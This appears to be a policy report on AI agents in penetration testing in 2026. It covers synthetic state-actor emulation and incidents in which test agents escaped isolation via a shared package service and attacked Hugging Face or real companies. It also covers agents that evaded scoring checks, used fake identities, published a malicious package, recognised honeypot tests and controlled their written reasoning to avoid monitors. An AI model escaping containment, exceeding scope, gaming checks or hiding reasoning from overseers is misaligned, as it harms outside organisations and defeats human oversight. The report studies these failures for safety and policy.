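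ARTEMIS also ran on models from 2025. AISI's scores have risen since then, so the same scaffold would probably do better with a newer model. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that agents can do useful work on a messy network than it is of how they rank against people now.

### Five state-linked groups against AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) put an active defender into the range and configured Opus 4.6 to imitate five groups that analysts link to Russia, China or North Korea. They based the instructions for each group on its page in MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which made CAI and one of the defending models.

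An AI defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attackers arrived. The two sides then competed for about five and a half hours. The team ran 20 experiments, one for each combination of five groups, two networks and two defenders. One defender was Opus 4.6 itself, and the other was Alias Robotics' much smaller model.

In the first network, which simulated a technology company with about 20 machines, the attackers won all ten experiments:

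| Group imitated | Machines taken from the Opus defender | Machines taken from the smaller defender | Techniques used that match the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 (Russia) | 6 | 12 | 71% |
| APT29 (Russia) | 3 | 6 | 80% |
| APT41 (China) | 4 | 11 | 64% |
| APT44 (Russia) | 2 | 10 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group (North Korea) | 8 | 10 | 55% |

The stronger defender limited the damage, losing 23 machines over five experiments while the smaller one lost 49. In the second network, which simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, nine of the ten attackers took no machines. The tenth took two, but only after the defender's session had ended.

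Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout determined the outcome. Attackers could move freely through the first network, while barriers between sections of the second kept them at its edge. This explanation is plausible, but two networks are too few to establish it. The first network's builders had also left passwords for attackers to find, and some defenders failed to change them. Barriers that stopped Opus 4.6 might not stop a newer model, since Astra got through a hardened network with three separate parts, although it had the router's help.

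The AI defenders are a poor guide to how a human security team would perform. They usually took between 8 minutes and a little over 2 hours to detect the attacker, but in three experiments they never did. One defender left a readable password behind while securing a machine, and the attacker found it. Another locked itself out of the systems it was protecting.

### Does the attacker behave like the adversary?

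The last column of the table gives the share of an agent's techniques that appear in the published profile of the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues think an overlap of 55% to 80% is close enough that an analyst could mistake the agents for the real groups, which would make it much harder to work out who was behind an attack.

The percentages are less impressive than they look, because an agent could score highly by using a few common techniques and leaving out everything that makes a group distinctive. None of the 20 experiments tested an agent without a group to imitate, so it is unclear how many techniques any competent attacker would have matched. The number may well be high, since all five versions started their attacks in the same way. In eight of the ten experiments in the first network, they also took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to control other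 machines, a technique that appears in none of the five profiles.

The agents also left out much of what makes such groups hard to catch. Only one tried to get in by deceiving an employee, and it failed. None wrote custom malware, disguised its communications or cleaned up its traces. The defenders mostly caught them because the agents scanned the network noisily or guessed passwords thousands of times. Some of these gaps probably come from the set-up. APT29 is known for staying hidden in a network for long periods, which an agent can't imitate in less than six hours. The instructions also came from MITRE's public profiles, which may be as incomplete as its emulation plans.

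These gaps matter little in an ordinary penetration test, where nobody needs to hide. But a bank buys a threat-led test to find out whether its staff would notice a particular group of attackers and stop it in time. A test can't show that if the agent reaches the goal without resembling the group.

The way testers score ranges makes this problem worse. If a model loses no points for setting off alarms, its score doesn't show whether it can avoid them, and training on that score wouldn't reward stealth. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should help. But a simulator would have to be good at hiding to imitate APT29 convincingly, and a cautious developer has more reason to leave that skill untrained than any other.

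Until agents get better at this, a bank learns more from failing such a test than from passing it. If its staff miss a noisy agent, they would almost certainly miss a careful intruder, and the bank has found an important weakness for a few hundred dollars. If they catch the agent, the bank has learned very little about whether they would catch APT29.

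## Whether attack agents stay within their authorised scope

A human penetration tester who leaves the agreed scope may be committing a crime. In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents similarly went outside their authorised scope during security exercises run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In every case, the testers had turned off the usual safeguards to measure how well the models could attack, so the cases are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves in ordinary use. They are more relevant to attack simulators, because approved testers also use models with some safeguards removed.

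### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong.

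The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another. But they shared an internal service that supplied software packages and had flaws OpenAI didn't know about. Agents used the service to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. OpenAI reported that, between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code inside Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

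About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but joined because it might help the group. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI says the agents attacked another company to steal solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They had found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they got them and wanted to get around that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented it.

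OpenAI staff had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

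Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the following day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, after a separate alert. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported.

OpenAI paused some training, shut down the research model and removed the package service from the test environment. High-risk tests now run behind two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says the expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

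METR's report is valuable because it comes from outside the company, but the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. METR didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule out that it had.

### AISI's tests on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test, directed at real people and organisations. They didn't have to break through any barrier, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had turned off the developers' filters. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

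Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs with the correct instructions.

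AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The activity had started on 25 July. AISI had general network monitoring but no system for watching the agents as they worked. It is now adding one, along with tighter limits on internet access and checks that each task has a solution within the rules.

### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic's cases all happened in exercises built by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems that were in scope. Anthropic describes these outcomes:

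- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
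- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down automatically. While looking for it, the model broke into unrelated organisations' systems. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic didn't notice any of this at the time. It began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the first three cases among 141,006 test runs. By 30 July it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic missed the Opus 4.6 case in its first search and found it in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

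In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had treated real systems as simulated because the prompt ruled out internet access. By September it no longer accepted that explanation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model mention real-world harm more often but didn't significantly change what it did. It abandoned its plan to publish the package only after it was told unambiguously that the target was live.

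The research model may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran it from the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

Anthropic has since added live monitoring and set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without safeguards. METR will also investigate these cases, initially for eight weeks. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

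Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### What happens when there is no authorised way in

Many of these agents went outside their authorised scope when they couldn't complete their task. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) were ones that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's prompts made the task look impossible, and some of Anthropic's models couldn't reach their targets.

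This is a problem for penetration testing because a well-secured system also gives the agent an impossible task. If the booking company has fixed its website, the agent should report that it found nothing. But an agent that has learned to keep going until it gets in may look for another route, such as through the card processor, which is only one connection away. OpenAI found that one of its research model's training runs had sometimes rewarded out-of-bounds probing, which became more common as the training went on.

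Giving the agent a legitimate way to stop may help. When Anthropic told its research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Reminders about scope helped too, but the effect wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped its attack 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder had come three turns earlier. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic inserted these reminders when the model was already close to a harmful action, so the results don't show how well stating a clear scope at the start would work. They suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on one instruction to keep working throughout a 15-hour test.

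The safeguards on ordinary products would probably have helped, since Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. But such filters also block penetration testers' work, so testers apply for special access. A monitor for unauthorised behaviour could stay on for them, although one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The safest course for the booking company's testers is to block the agent's connection to the card processor at the network level, so that the limit doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

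### Two sets of honeypot results

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would leave its assigned target. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Such bait is called a honeypot. OpenAI later reported a second set of honeypot results that included its cyber-specific models:

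| Test | Model | Runs in which the model attacked the honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% |
| First | Astra | 0% |
| Second | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% |
| Second | GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% |
| Second | Astra | 0% |

The 56% comes from OpenAI's first announcement, and its later system card gives 55.4%. Percentages from the two tests aren't comparable, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks for the first that were likely to make a model cheat. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol, and extra training in attack seems unlikely to have made the model ten times better at staying in scope. The second test was probably less likely to make a model stray.

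In the second test, GPT-6 Cyber attacked unauthorised systems at about one-eightieth of its predecessor's rate. That is a large improvement, but a rate of 0.07% would still mean 70 such attacks in 100,000 runs. That many runs is realistic, since Anthropic's first search alone covered 141,006. A small testing firm that used the model 100 times would have about a 7% chance of at least one such attack, if the rate were the same on real networks and each run were independent.

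However, runs may not be independent. In the Hugging Face case, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. A low average rate of going out of scope could therefore hide a small chance that many agents do so together.

A rate this low is also hard to measure. If it came from a single attack in about 1,400 runs, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. Astra's zeros are uncertain for the same reason, since a model that made no attacks in 1,000 runs could still have a true rate of about 0.3%.

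### When the model recognises the test

A honeypot result is also less reassuring if the model can tell that it is in a test, because a very low score could then hide a serious problem. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that GPT-6 Cyber recognised the honeypot in 99% of runs and always left it alone when it did. An overall attack rate of 0.07% would then mean that it attacked in 7% of the remaining runs, which are the ones that most resemble work on a real network.

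Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage, and at the highest reasoning setting the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. In the honeypot test, OpenAI found that when Astra reasoned about the evaluation, it mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible.

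Some of this awareness may also not appear in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Another test of Astra gave much more worrying results than the honeypots. AISI simulated hard security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it more explicitly. Clear wording evidently helps a great deal, but at the lower rate Astra would still attack out-of-scope targets in about 400 of every 100,000 runs.

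Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, which it was. If Astra attacked only because it recognised the simulation, the 12% would overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 also described its surroundings as simulated while it was attacking real companies. Recognising a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Penetration tests add to the confusion because they are tests of real systems that real people depend on.

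### Who is answerable for the damage

If the booking company's agent entered the card processor's network and stopped payments for an afternoon, the processor would probably have to sue for negligence, because criminal law may not cover an intrusion that nobody intended. It would have to show that someone's lack of reasonable care had cost it money.

The testing firm would be the obvious defendant, since it connected the agent and could have blocked the route to the processor. The 2026 cases suggest that reasonable care involves a written scope, limits enforced outside the model, a person monitoring the agent and a way for the agent to abandon the task. A firm that left an agent running overnight with only a prompt to restrain it would now struggle to argue in court that it had been careful.

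The developer's position is less clear. It knows more than its customers about how often the model exceeds its authorised scope, and customers generally can't retrain the model. But OpenAI's terms forbid tests that exceed their authorisation, so OpenAI could argue that the customer broke them. It could also argue that customers had notice of the risk from a published figure like 0.07%.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and operator. Responsibility was more divided in Anthropic's cases, because Irregular had built the test environment. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic and Irregular could agree on how to share any costs, but that wouldn't stop an injured outsider from suing either company.

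Victims can't sue over an intrusion they don't know about, and at least two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases learned of theirs only because Anthropic told them. Even then, a victim may find it hard to prove carelessness inside someone else's laboratory. Strict liability would remove the need for that proof by making the operator pay for the damage however careful it had been. But it would also give companies a reason not to search old records for incidents. METR similarly feared that its report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. A legal duty to report such incidents would help deter companies from keeping quiet.

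Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

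Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over these tests because the Act exempts research. The Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear how that applies to a test that was supposed to be sealed but reached real companies. The Commission also gained the power to impose these fines only on 2 August 2026, after the incidents, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year by then.

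## Whether access can be kept to defenders

A developer that reserves an attack simulator for defenders is counting on five conditions:

1. It has admitted the right people.
2. Their accounts stay in their hands.
3. The owner of each target has agreed to the attack.
4. Nobody steals or copies the model.
5. Attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

If any of these fails, attackers can get the ability the developer meant to withhold. The theft of an account is much easier to undo than the theft of a model, because the developer can close the account in minutes but can't recall the model.

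### Admitting the right people

An identity check ties an account to a real person or company. The developer can then look up the applicant's record and keep out people it has already banned, and the police have somebody to look for if the account is misused. But the check can't show what the applicant intends to do, because a criminal who has never been caught has the same clean record as an honest tester.

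Experience in security doesn't guarantee that someone will use access for defence either. In late 2025, two Americans pleaded guilty to extorting companies with ransomware. One had managed incident response at a security firm, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. Their work histories would have made both good candidates for an access programme.

When a developer gives an organisation access, it also relies on that organisation to know who its staff are. In another American case, North Korean workers used stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 legitimate companies. Anthropic requires background checks for its Red Team tier, which should help, but a good enough stolen identity can pass those too.

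Even if misuse is rare, some is likely when many people have access. Suppose 200 approved organisations each give 50 people access, and one user in 5,000 abuses it in a given year. Among these 10,000 users, the chance of at least one case of abuse that year is about 86%. But one rogue employee using a monitored account is much less dangerous than a model anyone can download, so this risk is more an argument for close monitoring than against vetting.

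Some attackers won't apply for vetted access and may try to bypass the safeguards on a public model instead. Anyone who got past Fable 5's filters would have much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted Mythos users. Evaluators have got past safeguards on released models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records weaknesses in every system its staff tested, although the strongest safeguards now take far more expert effort to defeat.

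Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which get some information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thinks someone will probably find one eventually. It plans to make universal jailbreaks difficult to produce and to detect their use quickly.

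### Keeping accounts with their owners

Both companies now require many of their users to use hardware keys and short-lived API keys. These protect well against stolen passwords, but less well against someone who has legitimate access and shares it. The best-known failure so far seems to have partly involved such sharing.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of outsiders had begun using it on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026) relayed that they got in partly because one of them worked for a third-party contractor. According to The Next Web, the group used a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own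 systems.

SiliconANGLE (2026) cited an unnamed person familiar with the group, who said it used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. This is only mildly reassuring, since it depends on that person's word. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that these outsiders had Mythos before CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, did.

The live demonstration is the most worrying detail because it means the group still had access some time after launch. Project Glasswing then had only about fifty hand-picked organisations, so it should have been easier to supervise than the larger programmes that followed. But nothing in the reports suggests that the group copied the model, so Anthropic could cut off its access, which Cobalt Strike's makers could never do to people with pirated copies.

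### Permission from the target's owner

A developer can see the request, the account and the model's answer, but it can't see whether the target's owner approved the test in writing. Once the account is open, the attestations and proof of approval that OpenAI and Anthropic ask for depend mostly on the customer's honesty.

Training a model to stay within scope, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, protects the card processor if the booking company's testers have written a proper scope. It doesn't restrict the model to defenders, because a criminal can also write a scope and list the booking company's servers in it.

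For public websites, a developer could ask for better evidence. Companies that issue security certificates already check that an applicant controls a site, for instance by having the applicant place a code on it. The booking company's owner could place a similar code on the company's site before the test. This check would be harder to arrange for an internal network, and it would prove control of the website but not the right to test the rented server it runs on.

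It would also not help with research on software that anyone can download. A researcher who looks for flaws in her own copy of a browser isn't breaking into anyone's system, so there is no owner to ask. But any exploit she finds will also work on other people's copies, and the developer can't ensure that she reports the flaw instead of selling it.

Because it is hard to check in advance whether a target has agreed to a test, developers rely on detecting misuse afterwards. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it identified them. By then the group had broken into a few of its targets. Anthropic has since expanded its detection, but the case suggests that monitoring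 is better at ending a campaign than at preventing the first break-in.

### When the developer can't see

Monitoring requires records because a provider that keeps no logs can filter each request as it arrives but can't connect harmless-looking requests from different days or search past requests for a newly discovered warning sign. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models only by searching old records.

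With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. It conceded that this hurt its relationships with customers. Those who run penetration tests have good reason to object, because the records describe how to get into a system. A patient intruder could also work for longer than 30 days. If a campaign lasted three months, Anthropic would never hold more than about a third of the records at once.

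The developer may also not know who is using the model if a cloud company or security firm resells it, because hundreds of users can appear as one large customer. The developer can require the reseller to identify users and keep logs, but has to trust it to do so. The plan to reach rural hospitals and water utilities through intermediaries adds to this problem, because each supplier is another place where the wrong people can get access, as the April case showed.

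### Theft and copying

An AI model's skill is stored in its parameters, which are just a large file. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The leading closed models may be several times larger but would still be easy to carry.

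Developers protect a model's parameters by giving few people access to them, encrypting them and limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. The limit can be low because customers receive text, which takes up little space. If a server could send only one megabit per second, a thief would need about a month to copy a 320-gigabyte model, so staff would have time to notice. The limit doesn't help if an employee can copy the model onto a drive and carry it out.

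In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of security for model parameters, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable states. RAND thought reaching this level would take much more investment over several years. Outsiders can't easily tell how far developers have got. A competent thief would keep quiet, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened.

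Rivals can also copy some of a model's ability without access to its parameters. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The suggestion remains unproven, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

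Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may be a poor way to copy attack skill, because a model that refuses to write exploits provides few examples to learn from. The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did badly at writing exploits. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 browser flaws, it never managed to run code of its choosing, while the most capable models did so on 20 of them on average. If distillation is the reason, refusals protect a model from copying as well as from misuse. An approved account, which can get exploits from the model, would also be much more useful to a rival than an ordinary one.

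### How far behind are the alternatives?

Developers have the least control over the fifth condition. AISI's often-repeated estimate that open models trail by four to eight months is about general ability and comes from outside data. Its later estimate of four to seven months comes from its own cyber tests.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 was about equal in cyber capabilities to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a score that combines several tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates it to 16 October 2026, making it the most recent of these estimates.

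| When | Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | AISI | General ability of open and closed models | 4–8 months |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Forecast of when many other companies will have models like Mythos Preview | 6–12 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tests | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 on cyber tests | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 on a combined cyber score | 6–7 months |

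The rows of the table measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Anthropic's forecast also covers rivals with closed models, who might restrict access to them.

At least one company beat that forecast. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave the model to selected security partners and held back the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It then published the parameters under a licence that lets people use and modify the model with few restrictions. Z.ai admitted that it would have no control over what they did with it.

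In September, five Anthropic researchers concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Less than four months earlier, Anthropic had predicted that this would take six to twelve months. In the researchers' simulated tests, GLM-5.3's safeguards failed between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attempts never succeeded against protected Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and has a lot at stake in restricting access. But the American institute had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

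GLM-5.3 seems to have nearly caught up with the best closed models of the time at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them. Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, put GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 at 78.0%. In a six-hour test of attack development, GLM-5.3 finished 130 tasks and Mythos 5 finished 247. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On CyberGym, which tests only whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

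Like most victims, the booking company is in trouble as soon as a freely available model is good enough to break into its systems, however far that model trails the best one. Kimi K3 took over AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, in one attempt out of ten. If that rate is about right, a criminal who tried a similar network ten times would have roughly a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

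As early as June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was no longer possible to confine these abilities to well-meaning users, and read a joint warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission of this. By late October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was asking *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) in response to a wave of critical flaws that people had started to call "Black October".

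Uren is right about attacks on small, weakly defended networks, but the claim goes too far if it covers the newest models. Nobody has shown an open model that can do what Astra did on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range. Lambert's evidence should also be read with care, because a large number of disclosed flaws may mean that defenders are finding them first.

### What chip rules change

The United States can make it harder for Z.ai and Moonshot to train their next models, though it can't force them to keep their parameters private. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they couldn't import them.

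Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. Suppose an open model is six months behind on the day it comes out. If its developer releases a new model every six months, the gap grows to twelve months just before each release. If the developer released one only once a year, the gap would grow to eighteen months.

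Chip rules don't stop attackers from using models that are already public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and attackers can rent that power cheaply almost anywhere. The rules can only delay the next equivalent model, perhaps by several months.

### Delay, direction and early access

American officials have also directly restricted who can use closed models. In the clearest case, an order of 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to turn off both models worldwide.

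The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was anything to worry about. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, and officials had described only a possible narrow jailbreak. The company examined a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The public has heard much less of the government's evidence than of Anthropic's reply, so it is hard to judge who was right about the risk.

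Two weeks later, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", but its letter did not mention relaxing the limits on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos has fewer safeguards, but officials may have trusted the vetting of a few users more than they trusted filters meant to restrain hundreds of millions.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit misuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities, and MeriTalk added that the company had promised closer cooperation with the government. Fable 5 came back the next day with extra guardrails, which sent some security questions to a weaker model. The government therefore delayed access and also influenced what ordinary customers could do with the model afterwards.

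The order's use of nationality is hard to justify as a way to identify defenders. It would have shut out a British hospital's security staff but not an American criminal. It also adds work for developers and their customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they may need ways to check their users' nationality. Four days after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a weaker model than Fable 5, to anyone who wanted it, and American officials could not switch it off.

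The US government has been more cautious about claiming models for itself, and its June executive order left early access voluntary. The resulting reviews assess some closed models for cyber risk but not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In August, Axios found signs that the administration was considering ways to regulate open models too. A rule for American developers would still not cover the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models.

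### Mostly a delay

Evidence from 2026 suggests that restricting access mostly delays attackers, by about four to seven months. The delay is temporary because the fifth condition eventually fails, however well the developer manages the other four. If each of those four has an independent 95% chance of holding for six months, the chance that they all hold is 81%. Better security could raise each figure to 99% and the combined chance to 96%, which helps a lot while the model is ahead of all others. It helps very little once people can download an equivalent for free, because attackers then have no need to steal the developer's model.

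Restricted access also deters some people. An employee of an approved testing firm who attacked a target without permission through a monitored account could be identified, fired and arrested. A foreign intelligence service has much less to fear. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude even though Anthropic could monitor its activity, and it lost little more than its accounts.

The gap between closed and open models could change quickly. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the sudden jumps that closed models made in April. Chip rules may also slow Chinese developers. But OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and if the gap stays at six to seven months, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model by about March or April 2027.

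## Whether early access leaves defenders better off

Keeping an attack simulator from criminals for four to seven months helps only if defenders fix flaws in that time. By early November 2026, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, and 23% of the issues in a similar programme that OpenAI supports. Companies that work on their own code have done better.

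### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Suppose Claude Mythos Preview flags a possible flaw in a free library that the dental booking company's website uses to process images. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls this a candidate, meaning any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem. If the flaw is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a report for the library's maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after its code. Anthropic sends other reports without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for them.

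The maintainers then write a fix, test it and release a new version. Anthropic normally keeps the details private until 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a fix comes out, whichever is sooner. The booking company stays exposed until one of its two programmers, or its hosting company, installs the new version.

Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for most of these stages. On 2 November they stood as follows:

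| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

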